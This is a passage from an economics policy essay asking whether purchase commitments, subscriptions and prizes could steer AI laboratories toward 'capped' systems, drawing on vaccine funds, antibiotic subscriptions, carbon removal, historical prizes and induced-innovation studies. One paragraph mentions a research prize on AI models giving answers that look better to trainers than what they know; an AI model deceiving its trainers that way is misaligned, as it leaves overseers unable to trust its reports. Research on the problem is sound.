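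Supply still fell short in the early years. According to MSF, a shortage of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries and left an estimated 26 million children without access. MSF says this happened because Pfizer and GSK built only the capacity their contracts required, and the contracts relied on forecasts that were too low. The final evaluation instead found that the forecasts were too optimistic overall and that manufacturers lost confidence in them. According to Kremer and colleagues, shortages were worse for rotavirus vaccine, which had no such fund.

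The final evaluation found no evidence that the AMC accelerated research on the new vaccines then in development. Jens Plahte had earlier interviewed executives at vaccine companies and concluded in 2012 that the AMC had not led GSK and Pfizer to develop their vaccines. The companies did improve the packaging by putting several doses in each vial, which made it cheaper to supply large numbers of children.

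If the fund encouraged any research, Serum's vaccine is the most likely example. Serum started work on it after the donors made their pledges, and Kremer and colleagues suggest that holding back some money for latecomers may have helped attract the company. But Serum also had substantial push funding, and its executive director had little faith in the AMC. He told a journalist that he had expected most of the money to go to large drug companies, with "maybe a few crumbs left for us".

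The people who first proposed AMCs had hoped for much more research. Their 2005 plan offered a market of about $3 billion for each new vaccine. Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2007 that such a vaccine would need about $3.1 billion in revenue, at present value, to match an ordinary commercial drug. The donors then spent half that sum on vaccines close to completion.

Kremer and colleagues think that politics pushes donors towards such choices. A company with a nearly finished product has much more at stake than one with only an early idea, so it has a strong reason to lobby for a fund, and for a specification that suits its product and shuts out rivals. Politicians also like results that arrive while they are in office. Laboratories with strong models and experienced lobbyists would probably press a health ministry in the same way, and the ministry might end up promising to buy something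 they had almost finished.

Holding money back for latecomers helps competition, which the final evaluation found to be weak in the pneumococcal scheme because Serum arrived so late. But when the product needs years of research, it also gives firms less reason to start, because the first to succeed can expect a smaller share of the fund. Donors who want both a first inventor and later competitors will probably need a larger fund.

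The pneumococcal AMC therefore increased production and probably sped up delivery, but it had little visible effect on the direction or speed of research. Nothing suggests that GSK or Pfizer dropped other work to fill the orders, and no donor wanted them to.

### Covid-19 orders and the research that followed

Governments bought Covid-19 vaccines on a far larger scale and usually combined promises to buy with grants. Operation Warp Speed, the US programme, paid for much of Moderna's clinical testing and ordered 100 million doses before the trials had finished. Pfizer took no US research money, and the US agreed to pay it only for doses of a vaccine that regulators had authorised. That made the order a purer pull incentive, although Pfizer's German partner, BioNTech, had a grant from the German government. The programme also paid for factories while trials were still running, so that companies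 could start production at once.

Companies had effective Covid-19 vaccines within a year, much faster than for any earlier disease. But governments used grants and orders together when almost everyone wanted a vaccine, so we can't tell how much the orders achieved alone.

COVAX, an international scheme to buy Covid-19 vaccines, had an AMC for lower-income countries. Its design drew heavily on the pneumococcal AMC. In September 2020, the Serum Institute of India (2020) announced that Gavi and the Gates Foundation had provided a total of $300 million in at-risk funding, so that the institute could start making doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The price would be at most $3 a dose.

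Rich countries had meanwhile ordered more doses directly from manufacturers than their populations needed. India then held back Serum's exports in spring 2021 during a severe wave of infections. That June, COVAX still forecast that its supplies would reach two billion doses in January 2022, partly because richer countries had agreed to share theirs (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *Gavi Board strengthens commitment to reaching the most vulnerable through routine immunisation*, 2021). By that January, COVAX had delivered only about one billion.

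This was displacement, as in the small model with fixed compute. Factories could make only so many doses in 2021, and each one that went to a rich country was unavailable to COVAX. Who got them depended on who paid more and ordered first. If chips were short, a buyer of capped AI would have to bid against frontier customers and investors with far more money, as COVAX did against the United States and Europe.

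Research was much easier to expand than production. Agarwal and Gaule report in *What does Covid-19 research and development response tell about innovation* that researchers worldwide started nearly 40 percent more clinical trials in 2020 than in 2019, while trials for diseases other than Covid-19 fell by less than 2 percent. For every 100 trials started in 2019, researchers added about 40 Covid-19 trials in 2020 and started at most two fewer for other diseases.

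This count probably understates the harm to other research. It counts a small test of an old drug the same as a vaccine trial with tens of thousands of volunteers, and it leaves out trials that had already begun but then stalled. The number of trials for other diseases might also have grown in a normal year. But lockdowns kept patients away from hospitals, so Covid-19 research drawing people away did not cause all of the fall. Even if the true loss was several times larger, most of the Covid-19 work added to total research rather than displacing work on other diseases.

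Agarwal and Gaule welcome this result because it suggests that the world can expand medical research quickly without giving up much elsewhere. It is discouraging for someone who wants capped AI to replace frontier work, because even with enormous government rewards and worldwide attention, researchers took on the new problem while continuing with most of the old ones.

Researchers had reasons besides demand to work on Covid-19 vaccines. The Economics Observatory, a British project that explains research to the public, suggests that a new disease may offer untried ideas and no established drugs to compete with. Altruism and the chance to make a reputation probably mattered too. *The COVID-19 pandemic and long-term incentives for developing vaccines* puts more weight on demand. It cites the more than 200 firms that tried to develop a Covid-19 vaccine, and suggests that research on Ebola and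 Zika vaccines had lagged because too few people needed them. The effects of demand and the other motives are hard to separate because Covid-19 created a vast market and a worldwide emergency at the same time.

Covid-19 is the clearest case here of research changing direction. The research also sped up, and production grew enormously. Urgency helped bring about these changes, and a contract for medical coding would give researchers none.

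### Paying for antibiotics whether or not doctors use them

Doctors try to reserve new antibiotics for the worst infections, because bacteria become resistant faster when many people take a drug. A company that is paid for each packet therefore earns little from these drugs.

The UK pays a fixed yearly fee for certain antibiotics, regardless of how much doctors prescribe. Under NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model*, experts set the fee by scoring a drug on its value to the health service. In England, a drug that earns at least half the available points gets £5 million a year, and one that earns 80 percent or more gets £20 million. A contract lasts three years at first but can run for up to 15, so a top-rated drug could bring in £300 million. In return, the company guarantees supply and agrees not to tie its sales staff's pay to antibiotic sales.

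A fixed fee of this kind would protect a developer of capped AI if hospitals switched to a better uncapped model. It would also remove the temptation to add capabilities to win more users. But without a co-payment as a market test, the health ministry would have to rely on experts to judge the product, as the NHS does.

There is little evidence yet that the subscription has changed research. NICE, the agency that assesses treatments for the NHS, reports in *A new model for evaluating and purchasing antimicrobials in the UK* that a pilot led to the first contracts in July 2022. Both drugs in the pilot, cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam, already had licences, so the pilot could not have caused their development.

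The permanent scheme has been slow to follow. NHS England invited bids in August 2024. Hodgson, the health minister responsible, wrote in a parliamentary answer, *Antimicrobials* (2026), that awards were likely in November 2026 and that contracts would begin in the first quarter of 2027. A government progress report in December confirmed the 2027 start, according to Marshall's *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027* (2026).

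*Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a report by the parliamentary Public Accounts Committee, calls the model "world-leading" and says it aims to encourage new antibiotics while helping to reduce their use. The terms favour drugs near the end of development, because a drug can qualify only if it has received a licence since the last round or is expected to receive one soon, for example within 12 months. A company that starts research now may need ten years or more to reach that point, and has no contract in the meantime. The NHS reviews its criteria every year, makes awards only if it has the budget, and can end a contract if it decides the drug is no longer worth the fee.

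Such a company faces the hold-up problem again. The scheme may still encourage early research by showing that the UK is willing to pay, but this is a much weaker promise than a locked fund. The promise would be stronger if more countries joined. The EU adopted new pharmaceutical laws in November 2026, and the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026) includes a call for Germany to use the voluntary subscription model.

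So far the UK scheme has changed how the NHS pays for a few existing drugs. Any effect on the direction or speed of research is still to come, and nobody can yet say whether work on antibiotics has displaced work on other medicines.

### Carbon removal before there was a market

Frontier, whose name is unrelated to frontier AI, is a fund through which companies jointly buy carbon removal. Its suppliers take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it, for instance by spreading crushed rock on fields or burying plant waste. According to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026), the fund started in 2022 with a plan to buy $1 billion of removal by 2030, on a model borrowed from the pneumococcal AMC. The new funding brings the total to $1.8 billion. Buyers in the new round include Stripe, Google, Shopify and Anthropic.

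Most of the money goes into offtakes, which are binding contracts to buy future tonnes at an agreed price if the supplier delivers them. In December 2025, for example, Frontier (2025) announced that its buyers would pay NULIFE, a Canadian company that turns organic waste into oil and stores it underground, $44.2 million for 122,000 tonnes between 2026 and 2030, or about $362 a tonne. Frontier also makes smaller, prepaid purchases from younger companies and gives research grants, so it mixes push and pull funding much as governments did for Covid-19.

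Frontier publishes running totals in *Progress*, which gives these figures for October 2026. The first row is the total minus the latest period.

| Period | Tonnes contracted | Tonnes delivered | Dollars contracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to November 2025 | about 1,592,000 | about 28,000 | $578 million |
| November 2025 to October 2026 | about 243,000 | about 64,000 | $101 million |
| Total | 1,835,427 | 91,837 | $679 million |

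Suppliers have delivered 5 percent of the tonnes Frontier has contracted, about 70 percent of that in the latest period. Much of the rest isn't due yet, since contracts like NULIFE's run for years. Frontier warns that some deliveries will be late and others may never happen. Because buyers pay for offtakes on delivery, they have probably spent only a small part of the $679 million.

Prices have not yet come down. Contracted tonnes cost an average of about $363 each up to November 2025 and about $415 afterwards, though the later contracts may involve different methods. Frontier thinks most methods could eventually cost between $60 and $300 a tonne. The buyers have also slowed their contracting, from $264 million in 2025, according to Frontier's *Annual update 2025*, to $101 million in the eleven months to October 2026.

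Frontier's best evidence that it changed research is the growth of the carbon removal field. Frontier says about a dozen companies worked on carbon removal in 2022 and hundreds do now, using more than 20 approaches. Its buyers signed the first commercial deals for several of these approaches, including adding alkaline minerals to the sea so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide. Many of these companies were further from a finished product than GSK and Pfizer were in 2007, so a promise to buy could do more to change what they worked on.

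Other buyers and governments also created demand for carbon removal, so its progress can't be attributed to Frontier alone. Microsoft, which is not part of the fund, bought roughly 90 percent of carbon removal credits in 2025, according to *Reflecting on Progress*, a review based on data from the market tracker CDR.fyi. The whole market had delivered more than a million tonnes by then, while Frontier's suppliers had delivered about 28,000 by November. Frontier may have influenced which early methods had a chance to develop more than it influenced the total amount of removal.

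Frontier is now narrowing that choice. It plans about 10 to 15 large purchases from companies whose methods could one day remove a billion tonnes a year, and it is dropping methods that look less promising. A large buyer can apparently steer work within a field that depends on its purchases. AI laboratories at the frontier don't depend on buyers of capped AI in this way, so such a buyer could more easily influence which capped products they build than how much frontier research they do.

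There appears to be no estimate of what the scientists and engineers at carbon removal companies would otherwise have done. The fund would count as a success even if they had all come from other climate work, as long as the new work was more useful. But buyers of capped AI would need to know where the researchers came from, because the aim is to draw them away from frontier work.

Frontier also expects its role to be temporary. It now favours projects in places where laws are likely to create steady demand by the time its contracts expire, and it estimates that the field will need hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2050. The pneumococcal fund prepared for the end of its subsidy by making suppliers accept a price ceiling on doses sold afterwards, and Gavi kept buying. Once a fund for capped AI ran out, hospitals would be free to buy the most capable model they could afford, unless a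 law or another buyer gave them a reason to choose a weaker one.

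## Do innovation prizes change what researchers work on?

Donors and governments have mostly used purchase commitments for products that were nearly ready, so these commitments are weak evidence on whether money can redirect research. Prizes provide better evidence because a few societies ran them for decades and kept records of who entered. Economists can use those records to check whether inventors changed fields to win.

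### A century of farm machinery

From 1839, the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered prizes at its annual show for better ploughs, reapers, steam engines and other farm machines. The society published its list of prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the entries, sometimes on working farms. For *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2011), Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards up to 1939 and matched them with British patents.

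Doubling the number of cash prizes in a category raised entries by 23 percent, according to the 2011 paper. Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that designs and runs prizes, gives 33 percent in its summary of the 2012 version. But a firm can enter a machine it would have built anyway, so the economists also looked at patents.

The society may have offered prizes in fields where inventors were already busy, so a simple count of patents could be misleading. Between 1856 and 1872, it rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed three-year cycle, so a group's turn had nothing to do with how fast its technology was advancing. In those years, each extra medal was associated with about 8 percent more patents in its category, and with 18 percent more patents that inventors later paid £50 to keep in force, a sign that they were valuable. The second result weakens once the economists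 account for cash prizes offered at the same time, and they found no reliable effect on patents over the whole century.

Brunt and colleagues then asked whether the extra inventions displaced others. Of the 454 people who entered at least twice during the rotation years, 95 changed category, but the economists found no sign that prizes caused the changes. Inventors who never entered the contests also patented more in categories with medals, perhaps because they could see from the prize list which problems farmers wanted solved. In the 2011 paper, the economists conclude that redirected effort can't explain the increase, but in the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), they write that it explains part of it.

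This suited the society, which wanted more invention overall, but a buyer of capped AI would want the opposite result. The study may have missed some displacement, since it tracked moves only among twelve categories of farm technology. An engineer who gave up textile machinery to design ploughs would have looked like a newcomer. Some inventors may also have held a machine back until its category was next up for a prize, which would make the prizes seem to produce more invention than they did.

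### Money or publicity?

The cash was rarely enough to pay for an invention. On average it was about a third of the price of a single winning machine, and manufacturers complained in 1848 that even the winners didn't recover their expenses. For a given number of prizes, larger ones attracted slightly fewer entries, but an extra gold medal was associated with 53 percent more entries. The medal estimate is shaky, because the society announced only 16 gold medals in the years studied and often offered cash in the same categories. Still, a medal was valuable advertising at a show that typically drew about 100,000 visitors.

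Moser and Nicholas (2013), in *Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, found a similar pattern at the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London. Judges there gave awards to inventions already on display, rather than offering money in advance for work on a particular problem. After 1851, US patenting in the winning technologies rose by 40 percent compared with other exhibits, even after adjusting for earlier trends and patent quality. A comparison with technologies featured on the front page of *Scientific American* suggested that publicity was an important reason for the increase.

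Publicity is a cheap way to steer research when inventors don't know where the opportunities are. Frontier laboratories already get plenty of attention and know that hospitals want help with medical coding, so a medal for a capped model would probably have little effect on what they work on. It could have more effect on a small company that hospitals have never heard of.

Inventors with something valuable to sell may ignore prizes. The Royal Society of Arts offered thousands of prizes between 1750 and 1850, but inventors of marketable items usually took out patents instead, according to *Prestige and Profit*. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to choose between a prize and a patent, whereas an agricultural society let them have both. A prize that required a laboratory to give up frontier work would force a similar choice, and most laboratories would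 presumably keep the frontier work.

### Inside a modern grand prize

In 2009, the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize offered $10 million for commercially producible cars that could travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. For *Grand Innovation Prizes* (2012), Murray, Stern and colleagues interviewed and surveyed the teams during the contest, watched the main events and compared what they saw with economic theory. According to XPRIZE, the foundation that ran the contest, 111 teams entered 136 vehicles, and three teams split the money in September 2010.

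*Using prizes to spur innovation* (MIT News, 2012) describes a survey of entrants in one contest, who said they wanted publicity, new markets and fun. For many of them, winning was not a significant motive, though entrants may understate their interest in money. In a thesis on the same contest, *Incentive competitions as a policy tool for technological innovation*, Campbell found that teams more interested in payment tended to do better and those more interested in recognition tended to do worse. Publicity may therefore attract many entrants while money matters more to the teams likely to win, although this is a correlation from one contest.

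Prizes in practice differed from theory in several ways. Burstein and Murray point out in *Innovation Prizes in Practice and Theory* that economists usually model a prize as payment for giving an invention to the public. Modern winners, however, generally keep their patents. In a model, the sponsor writes the rules once, but the car contest's organisers, who had planned one race for one class of vehicle, split the field into two divisions and added two more races. They also had to pay for all these events, a cost that Murray says governments tend to forget.

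The largest difference is in wasted effort. In theory, a well-designed prize attracts just enough work to solve the problem, and Murray told MIT News that economists are "horrified" to hear of a hundred teams duplicating one another. Sponsors accept the duplication because they don't know which approach will succeed. A buyer of capped AI might welcome it, because teams trying to build the same capped system aren't working on something stronger.

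Luciano Kay's study of two space prizes found that each drew about ten times its purse in research spending. The $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight drew more than $100 million, and a $2 million contest to build lunar landers drew about $20 million. But a buyer also needs to know where that money came from. In the car contest, most of it came from team members, their friends and their families. Little of it can have come from the big carmakers' research budgets, and the published findings contain no evidence that those companies changed their plans.

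### What AI's own prizes produced

In *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues propose prizes of at least $1 million each for 18 useful advances in AI, such as an assistant that helps scientists keep up with new research. They want technology philanthropists to pay. Several of the proposed products resemble the modest tools that a buyer of capped AI would want, but the purpose is to add useful work while AI in general keeps advancing. To support the idea, they list what happened to 18 earlier prizes, some of them for AI:

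| Outcome by December 2024 | Number | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Awarded | 12 | Private spaceflight, efficient cars, oil clean-up, children's learning, ocean mapping, carbon reduction, women's safety, AI for global problems, robot avatars, Netflix film ratings, DARPA driverless vehicles, Kaggle data contests |
| Partly awarded | 1 | Handheld medical scanner |
| Ended without a winner | 2 | Cheap genome sequencing, private Moon landing |
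| Still running | 3 | Rainforest surveying, carbon removal, quantum computing |

The 12 awarded prizes took a median of three years. Cuéllar and colleagues call the success rate high, but they chose the prizes as examples, and an award shows only that someone reached the goal, not that the prize was the reason. The genome prize's organisers, for example, cancelled it in 2013 after companies had made sequencing much cheaper for ordinary commercial reasons. Even Challenge Works, which has designed more than 100 prizes and has an interest in promoting them, concedes that few studies convincingly establish what would have happened without one.

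A team can also win a prize with something the sponsor doesn't need. Netflix paid $1 million in 2009 to a team that improved its predictions of film ratings by 10 percent, then decided the full winning system wasn't worth the engineering work to deploy it.

The driverless-vehicle contests are the best example of AI prizes influencing a whole industry. In 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross the Mojave Desert by itself. The best entry travelled about seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize, and in October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Stanford University's vehicle won. Carnegie Mellon University won a third contest, on mock city streets, in 2007.

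Google started a driverless-car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and recruited Chris Urmson, the technical director of Carnegie Mellon's. That project became Waymo, which sells rides in driverless taxis. Uber, the big carmakers and many start-ups joined in and spent billions of dollars. Universities had worked on driverless cars since the 1980s, and sensors and computers were improving anyway, so nobody can say how much the contests sped up the industry's arrival. But the contests trained the people who built the industry and showed investors that the problem was solvable.

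DARPA spent only a few million dollars on prize money because companies took over development once they saw a chance to profit. They developed the technology for taxis, where they expected customers, rather than for the military vehicles DARPA had wanted. The sponsor of a prize for capped AI couldn't count on the same help, because companies would probably have a commercial incentive to make the winning system more capable after the contest.

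Prizes for AI safety have been much smaller. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, invited proposals for getting an AI model to give answers that match the information it holds, even when a false answer would look better to its trainers. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 main prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. None solved the problem, though some gave the center new ideas to examine.

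Later that year, a group of researchers offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The judges gave 11 third prizes and no first or second prize. When a team at Google tried the winning tasks on a bigger model, performance recovered on six of them. OpenAI then used one of the tasks to show that GPT-4 had overcome a weakness of its earlier models. This is a small example of spillover from a safety contest, since its entries gave a frontier laboratory a new test for its next model.

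### What happens after someone wins

*How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a prize for reaching a fixed goal can motivate people for many years. But the incentive stops when someone wins, so once the ministry had paid the prize, the winner would lose nothing by making its capped coding model more capable.

The ministry could hold a new contest every year, as the agricultural society did, but that gets expensive. The society's tractor trials alone cost almost £5,000 in 1920, and it had to cut back its competitions over time. The ministry could instead pay the prize in yearly instalments for as long as the winning model stays below the ceiling. The prize would then work much like the fixed fee the NHS pays for antibiotics, and would cover the winning product but not the rest of the firm's research.

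Winners also keep what they have learned. Soon after the $10 million spaceflight prize, the winner secured a $250 million contract with Virgin Galactic, according to Challenge Works. Kay argues that teams must keep the rights to their work, because they rely on private investors, who want something to sell afterwards. If the ministry banned the winner from ever building past the ceiling, many investors would stay away. Putting the winning design in the public domain, as in the economists' model, would mean frontier laboratories could use it too.

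### The people who enter

Prizes are unusually good at attracting outsiders. Kay classed 18 of the 26 teams in the spaceflight contest as unconventional, meaning they came from outside the field. In the car contest, Campbell found that 35 percent of the teams had not existed before. Of the rest, 30 percent had been informal groups and 17 percent had worked on something other than vehicles, so well under half of all the teams had started as formal vehicle teams. Victorian manufacturers noticed this too, and complained that the agricultural society's prizes were "an undue stimulus to competition".

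Most sponsors want outsiders because they bring new ideas. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani examined 9,661 software contests and found that extra competitors made the average entrant perform worse, but improved the winning entry on problems that needed several kinds of knowledge. A buyer of capped AI wants a better winner, but also wants to draw researchers away from the frontier. New teams of doctors, students and retired programmers could build excellent capped models without changing what any frontier laboratory works on.

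Supporters of a prize could reply that outsiders might build a separate industry in limited systems. The lunar lander contest gives this some support. According to Kay, nobody had been actively developing that narrow kind of rocket, and small independent groups, some with backgrounds in software, came up with simple, cheap designs. Firms that specialised in capped AI could likewise develop simple, cheap systems and then take customers from frontier models. They would also have a commercial reason, which no large group of companies has today, to lobby for rules that favour limited systems.

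This is probably the best argument for a capped prize, but it depends on the new firms surviving. In *The incentives and disincentives of innovation prizes*, Bhushan surveyed teams that dropped out of the car contest and found that they had entered partly to raise money and then couldn't raise enough. New AI firms would also need customers after the contest, and hospitals might prefer an uncapped model. Firms that built their products by distilling frontier models might still depend on the companies they were meant to replace. Firms that became strong independent developers could add to the pressure to race, or could lose their best people to frontier laboratories, as Stanford and Carnegie Mellon lost theirs to Google. A sponsor that wanted a lasting industry would therefore need to follow the prize with steady purchases and favour teams that could build their systems without a frontier laboratory's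 help.

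## When demand shifts, does research leave its old line?

The records of past prizes show that inventors respond to rewards, but reveal little about what those inventors would otherwise have done. Economists who study induced innovation, meaning change in the amount or direction of research caused by prices, market size or policy, can often learn more by following patents, drug trials and grant applications over decades to see what happens when demand shifts. Their work, which people cite as proof that money steers research, contains two separate findings. One is that research grows where demand grows, which can happen without reducing other research. The other is displacement, in which research on something else shrinks.

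### Larger markets attract more research

It is hard to measure how a market affects research, because research also affects the market. A scientific breakthrough can produce both new drugs and new customers. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using changes in the age of the US population. As a large generation ages, it raises demand for one group of medicines after another, regardless of scientific progress. When the potential market for a category of drugs grew by 1 percent, the number of new drugs in that category rose by 4 to 6 percent. That count includes generics, which are copies of existing drugs, but in another version of the paper Acemoglu and Linn estimated a rise of about 5 percent for non-generic drugs alone.

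Economists call such a figure an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that goes with a 1 percent change in another. Suppose companies normally introduce 20 new drugs in a category every five years. If the market grows by 10 percent and the elasticity is 5, the number of new drugs rises by about 50 percent, to about 30.

In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014) used newer data and methods and found an elasticity of only 0.23. In the same example, the number of new drugs would rise by about 2 percent, or less than half a drug. They calculate that one new chemical entity, a drug with a new active ingredient, requires $2.5 billion of extra revenue on average. Making and distributing the drug takes nearly half of that, leaving about $1.25 billion to cover the cost of inventing it, which accountants put at $800 million to $1 billion.

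The lower estimate is easier to believe. If a market grows by 10 percent and the number of drugs by 50 percent, the average drug earns 27 percent less. Companies would accept that only if drugs had been extremely profitable to begin with. A buyer who relied on the higher estimate would expect far too much from a modest fund.

Vaccine makers also respond to demand, but mainly in clinical trials. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, by the economist Amy Finkelstein, examines policies meant to get more people to take existing vaccines. After these policies, companies ran 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines against the same diseases. An earlier working paper, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, puts the extra investment at 5 to 6 cents for each additional dollar of yearly revenue. It reports no detectable increase in patents or in preclinical research, where fundamentally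 new vaccines would begin. Some of the extra research was wasteful from society's point of view, though the waste was small.

If AI companies responded in the same way, a promise to buy medical coding models would lead them to do more adapting and testing of existing models. The people who do that work often don't design the next frontier model.

None of these elasticities shows where the extra research came from. Acemoglu and Linn compared categories of drugs, so they could have found a similar result whether companies hired new scientists for a growing category or moved them from a shrinking one. Drug buyers have little reason to care which happened, but a buyer of capped AI would succeed only if the researchers came from frontier work.

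### Fuel prices and car engines

The car industry provides better evidence of displacement, because researchers can count work on both the old product and the new one. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, collected car patents from 80 countries over several decades. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, and patents on the internal combustion engine as dirty. To leave out trivial inventions, they counted only those patented in all three of Europe, Japan and the United States.

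The economists then looked at how carmakers reacted to fuel prices, which differ between countries mainly because of tax. General Motors depends more on American drivers and Toyota more on Japanese ones, so a tax rise in one country affects some carmakers much more than others. This let the economists separate the effect of fuel prices from worldwide trends that affected every carmaker.

Car firms that faced higher fuel prices patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. A buyer of capped AI wants a similar shift, and this one happened inside large companies with long experience of the old product. But expensive fuel shifted their research by making petrol cars less attractive to drivers, which made petrol engines less profitable to improve. A promise to buy capped AI wouldn't make frontier models more expensive to use, so the car study is much better evidence for a charge on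 frontier AI than for a purchase scheme.

It also points to a problem with charges. Aghion and colleagues call inventions "grey" if they help a petrol engine use less fuel. In their model, a higher fuel price could either encourage or discourage this work, since it shrinks the market for petrol cars but makes every litre saved more valuable. A charge on frontier compute would have the same two effects. Laboratories would train fewer large models, but they would gain more from getting the same capability out of less compute. If they succeeded, the charge would restrain the frontier less each year.

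### Why firms stay with what they know

Aghion and colleagues also found that carmakers with many past dirty patents tended to produce more of them, and that the same was true of clean patents. Economists call this path dependence. Firms also did more clean research when their inventors lived in countries where other companies were doing it.

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, by Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, set out a theory of this in 2012. In their model, an economy makes its goods with inputs from a clean sector and a dirty one, and scientists choose which sector's machines to improve. A more advanced sector has more customers, so an improvement there earns more. If customers can switch easily between clean and dirty goods, this advantage attracts more research to whichever sector is ahead.

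An invented example shows how the gap widens. Suppose petrol engines have a quality of 10, electric motors have a quality of 5, and a year of research improves either one by 20 percent. That year adds 2 points to petrol engines but only 1 to electric motors, so everyone works on petrol, and the gap grows from 5 points to 7. If a government had instead paid enough at the start to move all the research to electric motors, their quality would have reached 10.4 after four years, while petrol engines stayed at 10. Researchers would then have kept working on electric motors without the government's payments.

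Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combining a tax on the dirty input with a subsidy for clean research, to correct two problems. Users of the dirty input ignore the damage it does, and the tax corrects that. Scientists also ignore how much their work will help later scientists, so too few of them start on the clean technology while it is behind. A high enough tax could redirect them without a subsidy, but it would make dirty goods very expensive while people still had no good alternative.

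A fund for capped AI would provide something like the subsidy without the tax. A subsidy for electric cars can end if they become better than petrol cars, but a capped system must by definition stay behind the frontier in general capability. It could still win customers by being cheaper or making fewer mistakes at one task. If it didn't, the buyer would have to keep paying for the research to continue.

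In the example, petrol research also stops completely while electric motors catch up. The equivalent here would be every frontier laboratory accepting the contract. If only one accepted, the others would continue improving their models, and the payment needed to keep customers on the capped system would rise over time.

The theory also assumes that clean and dirty knowledge are largely separate, so a year of research on batteries does little to improve petrol engines. But AI developers use many of the same methods, chips and staff for weak models as for strong ones, and can distil one into the other. Experience with frontier models would therefore not stop a laboratory from taking up capped work, and years of capped work wouldn't make it harder to return to the frontier.

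### Which work gives way?

A firm that takes up new research needs staff and money for it. Popp and Newell (2009), in *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, tried to trace where American companies got them when they did more energy research.

They began with whole industries. In industries that spent less than 5 percent of their research budgets on energy, spending did not fall when energy research increased elsewhere in the economy, so energy companies were apparently not drawing money away from food or machinery research. For industries that did a lot of energy research, the estimates were too imprecise for a firm conclusion.

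Popp and Newell then examined patents from individual firms between 1970 and 1999, allowing for each firm's sales, capital and debt. Among 31 companies working on alternative energy, each extra energy patent went with roughly one fewer patent of another kind, which would be complete displacement. But this result was statistically clear in only one of the six main versions of the analysis, so it is suggestive at best. Among 13 firms with patents on cleaner or more efficient vehicles, they found no sign of displacement, though they had less data and trust this result less.

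They suggest that access to funding may explain the difference. A firm that can't finance all its good ideas has to drop one to take up another. The vehicle companies were larger and probably had easier access to funds. The alternative-energy firms also seemed to patent more after their sales rose, as one would expect if a shortage of cash had been holding them back.

A pull incentive could have opposite effects on a laboratory that is short of cash before and after the buyer pays. The laboratory has no income from the contract while it builds the capped system, so it may have to take staff and chips from frontier work. Once the buyer pays, the laboratory can use the profit to move them back.

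The absence of displacement among vehicle firms is compatible with the finding that high fuel prices reduce work on petrol engines, because the two studies measured different things. Popp and Newell looked at whether energy research used up resources that a firm needed for its other work, while Aghion and colleagues looked at whether higher fuel prices made work on petrol engines less worthwhile. A company that can easily afford both lines of research will still cut one if it stops being profitable.

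Popp and Newell also examined the patents of 12 oil companies. In years when alternative energy made up a larger share of them, oil refining made up a smaller one, with a correlation of −0.70 (−1 would mean that the two always moved in exactly opposite directions). The link with pollution control was weaker, at −0.39. Between 1973 and 1987, when alternative-energy research rose and fell again, the share for drilling wells also moved in the opposite direction. Shares have to add up to 100 percent, so some of this is automatic. Still, alternative energy seems to have displaced mostly research on finding more oil and processing it better, a loss that anyone worried about the climate would welcome.

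The new work was fairly close to the old. About two-thirds of these oil companies' alternative-energy patents, under the broad definition used for the 31 firms, were for turning coal into gas or liquid fuel. The companies had moved to another fossil fuel, where their knowledge of chemistry and refining was still useful. A frontier laboratory that distilled its main model to fill a contract would be staying just as close to its existing work.

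Rules can force a sharper change. Popp and Newell cite a survey by Roediger-Schluga, published in 2003, of Austrian firms facing new government limits on solvent fumes. Most of the firms had cancelled or postponed other research to do the environmental work. They had to comply, whereas a laboratory can turn down a purchase contract.

### The price of moving a scientist

Even when a firm or funder wants to change direction, the researchers may not. The economist Kyle Myers measured their reluctance at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. Most applicants propose their own topics, but the agency also sets money aside for topics it chooses and invites scientists to compete for that money. For each of these calls, Myers could see which scientists applied, how much money was on offer and how close the topic was to each scientist's earlier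 publications. An algorithm scored closeness by how many unusual subjects two documents shared.

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) concludes that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change their topics even slightly. In the online appendix, Myers estimates that a scientist would need about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from past work, roughly the typical gap between one application and the average. Expected funding is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of getting it. The abstract of an early draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the difference at an extra $1 million a year.

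The appendix illustrates how small such a change is with the example of a team that has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project, while testing a vaccine against a relative of HIV in monkeys would be about average in closeness. The fourfold increase is the price of getting the team to choose the HIV-related project over the dengue one, although both are vaccine trials in the same animals.

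Switching fields is costly partly because a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. Scientists also have knowledge that loses its value in a new field, and they have preferences about what they work on. The estimated cost may be too high for an attractive subject, because NIH staff use these calls partly to fill neglected areas, which scientists may avoid for other reasons. Myers also found that the calls seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the calls' extra cost.

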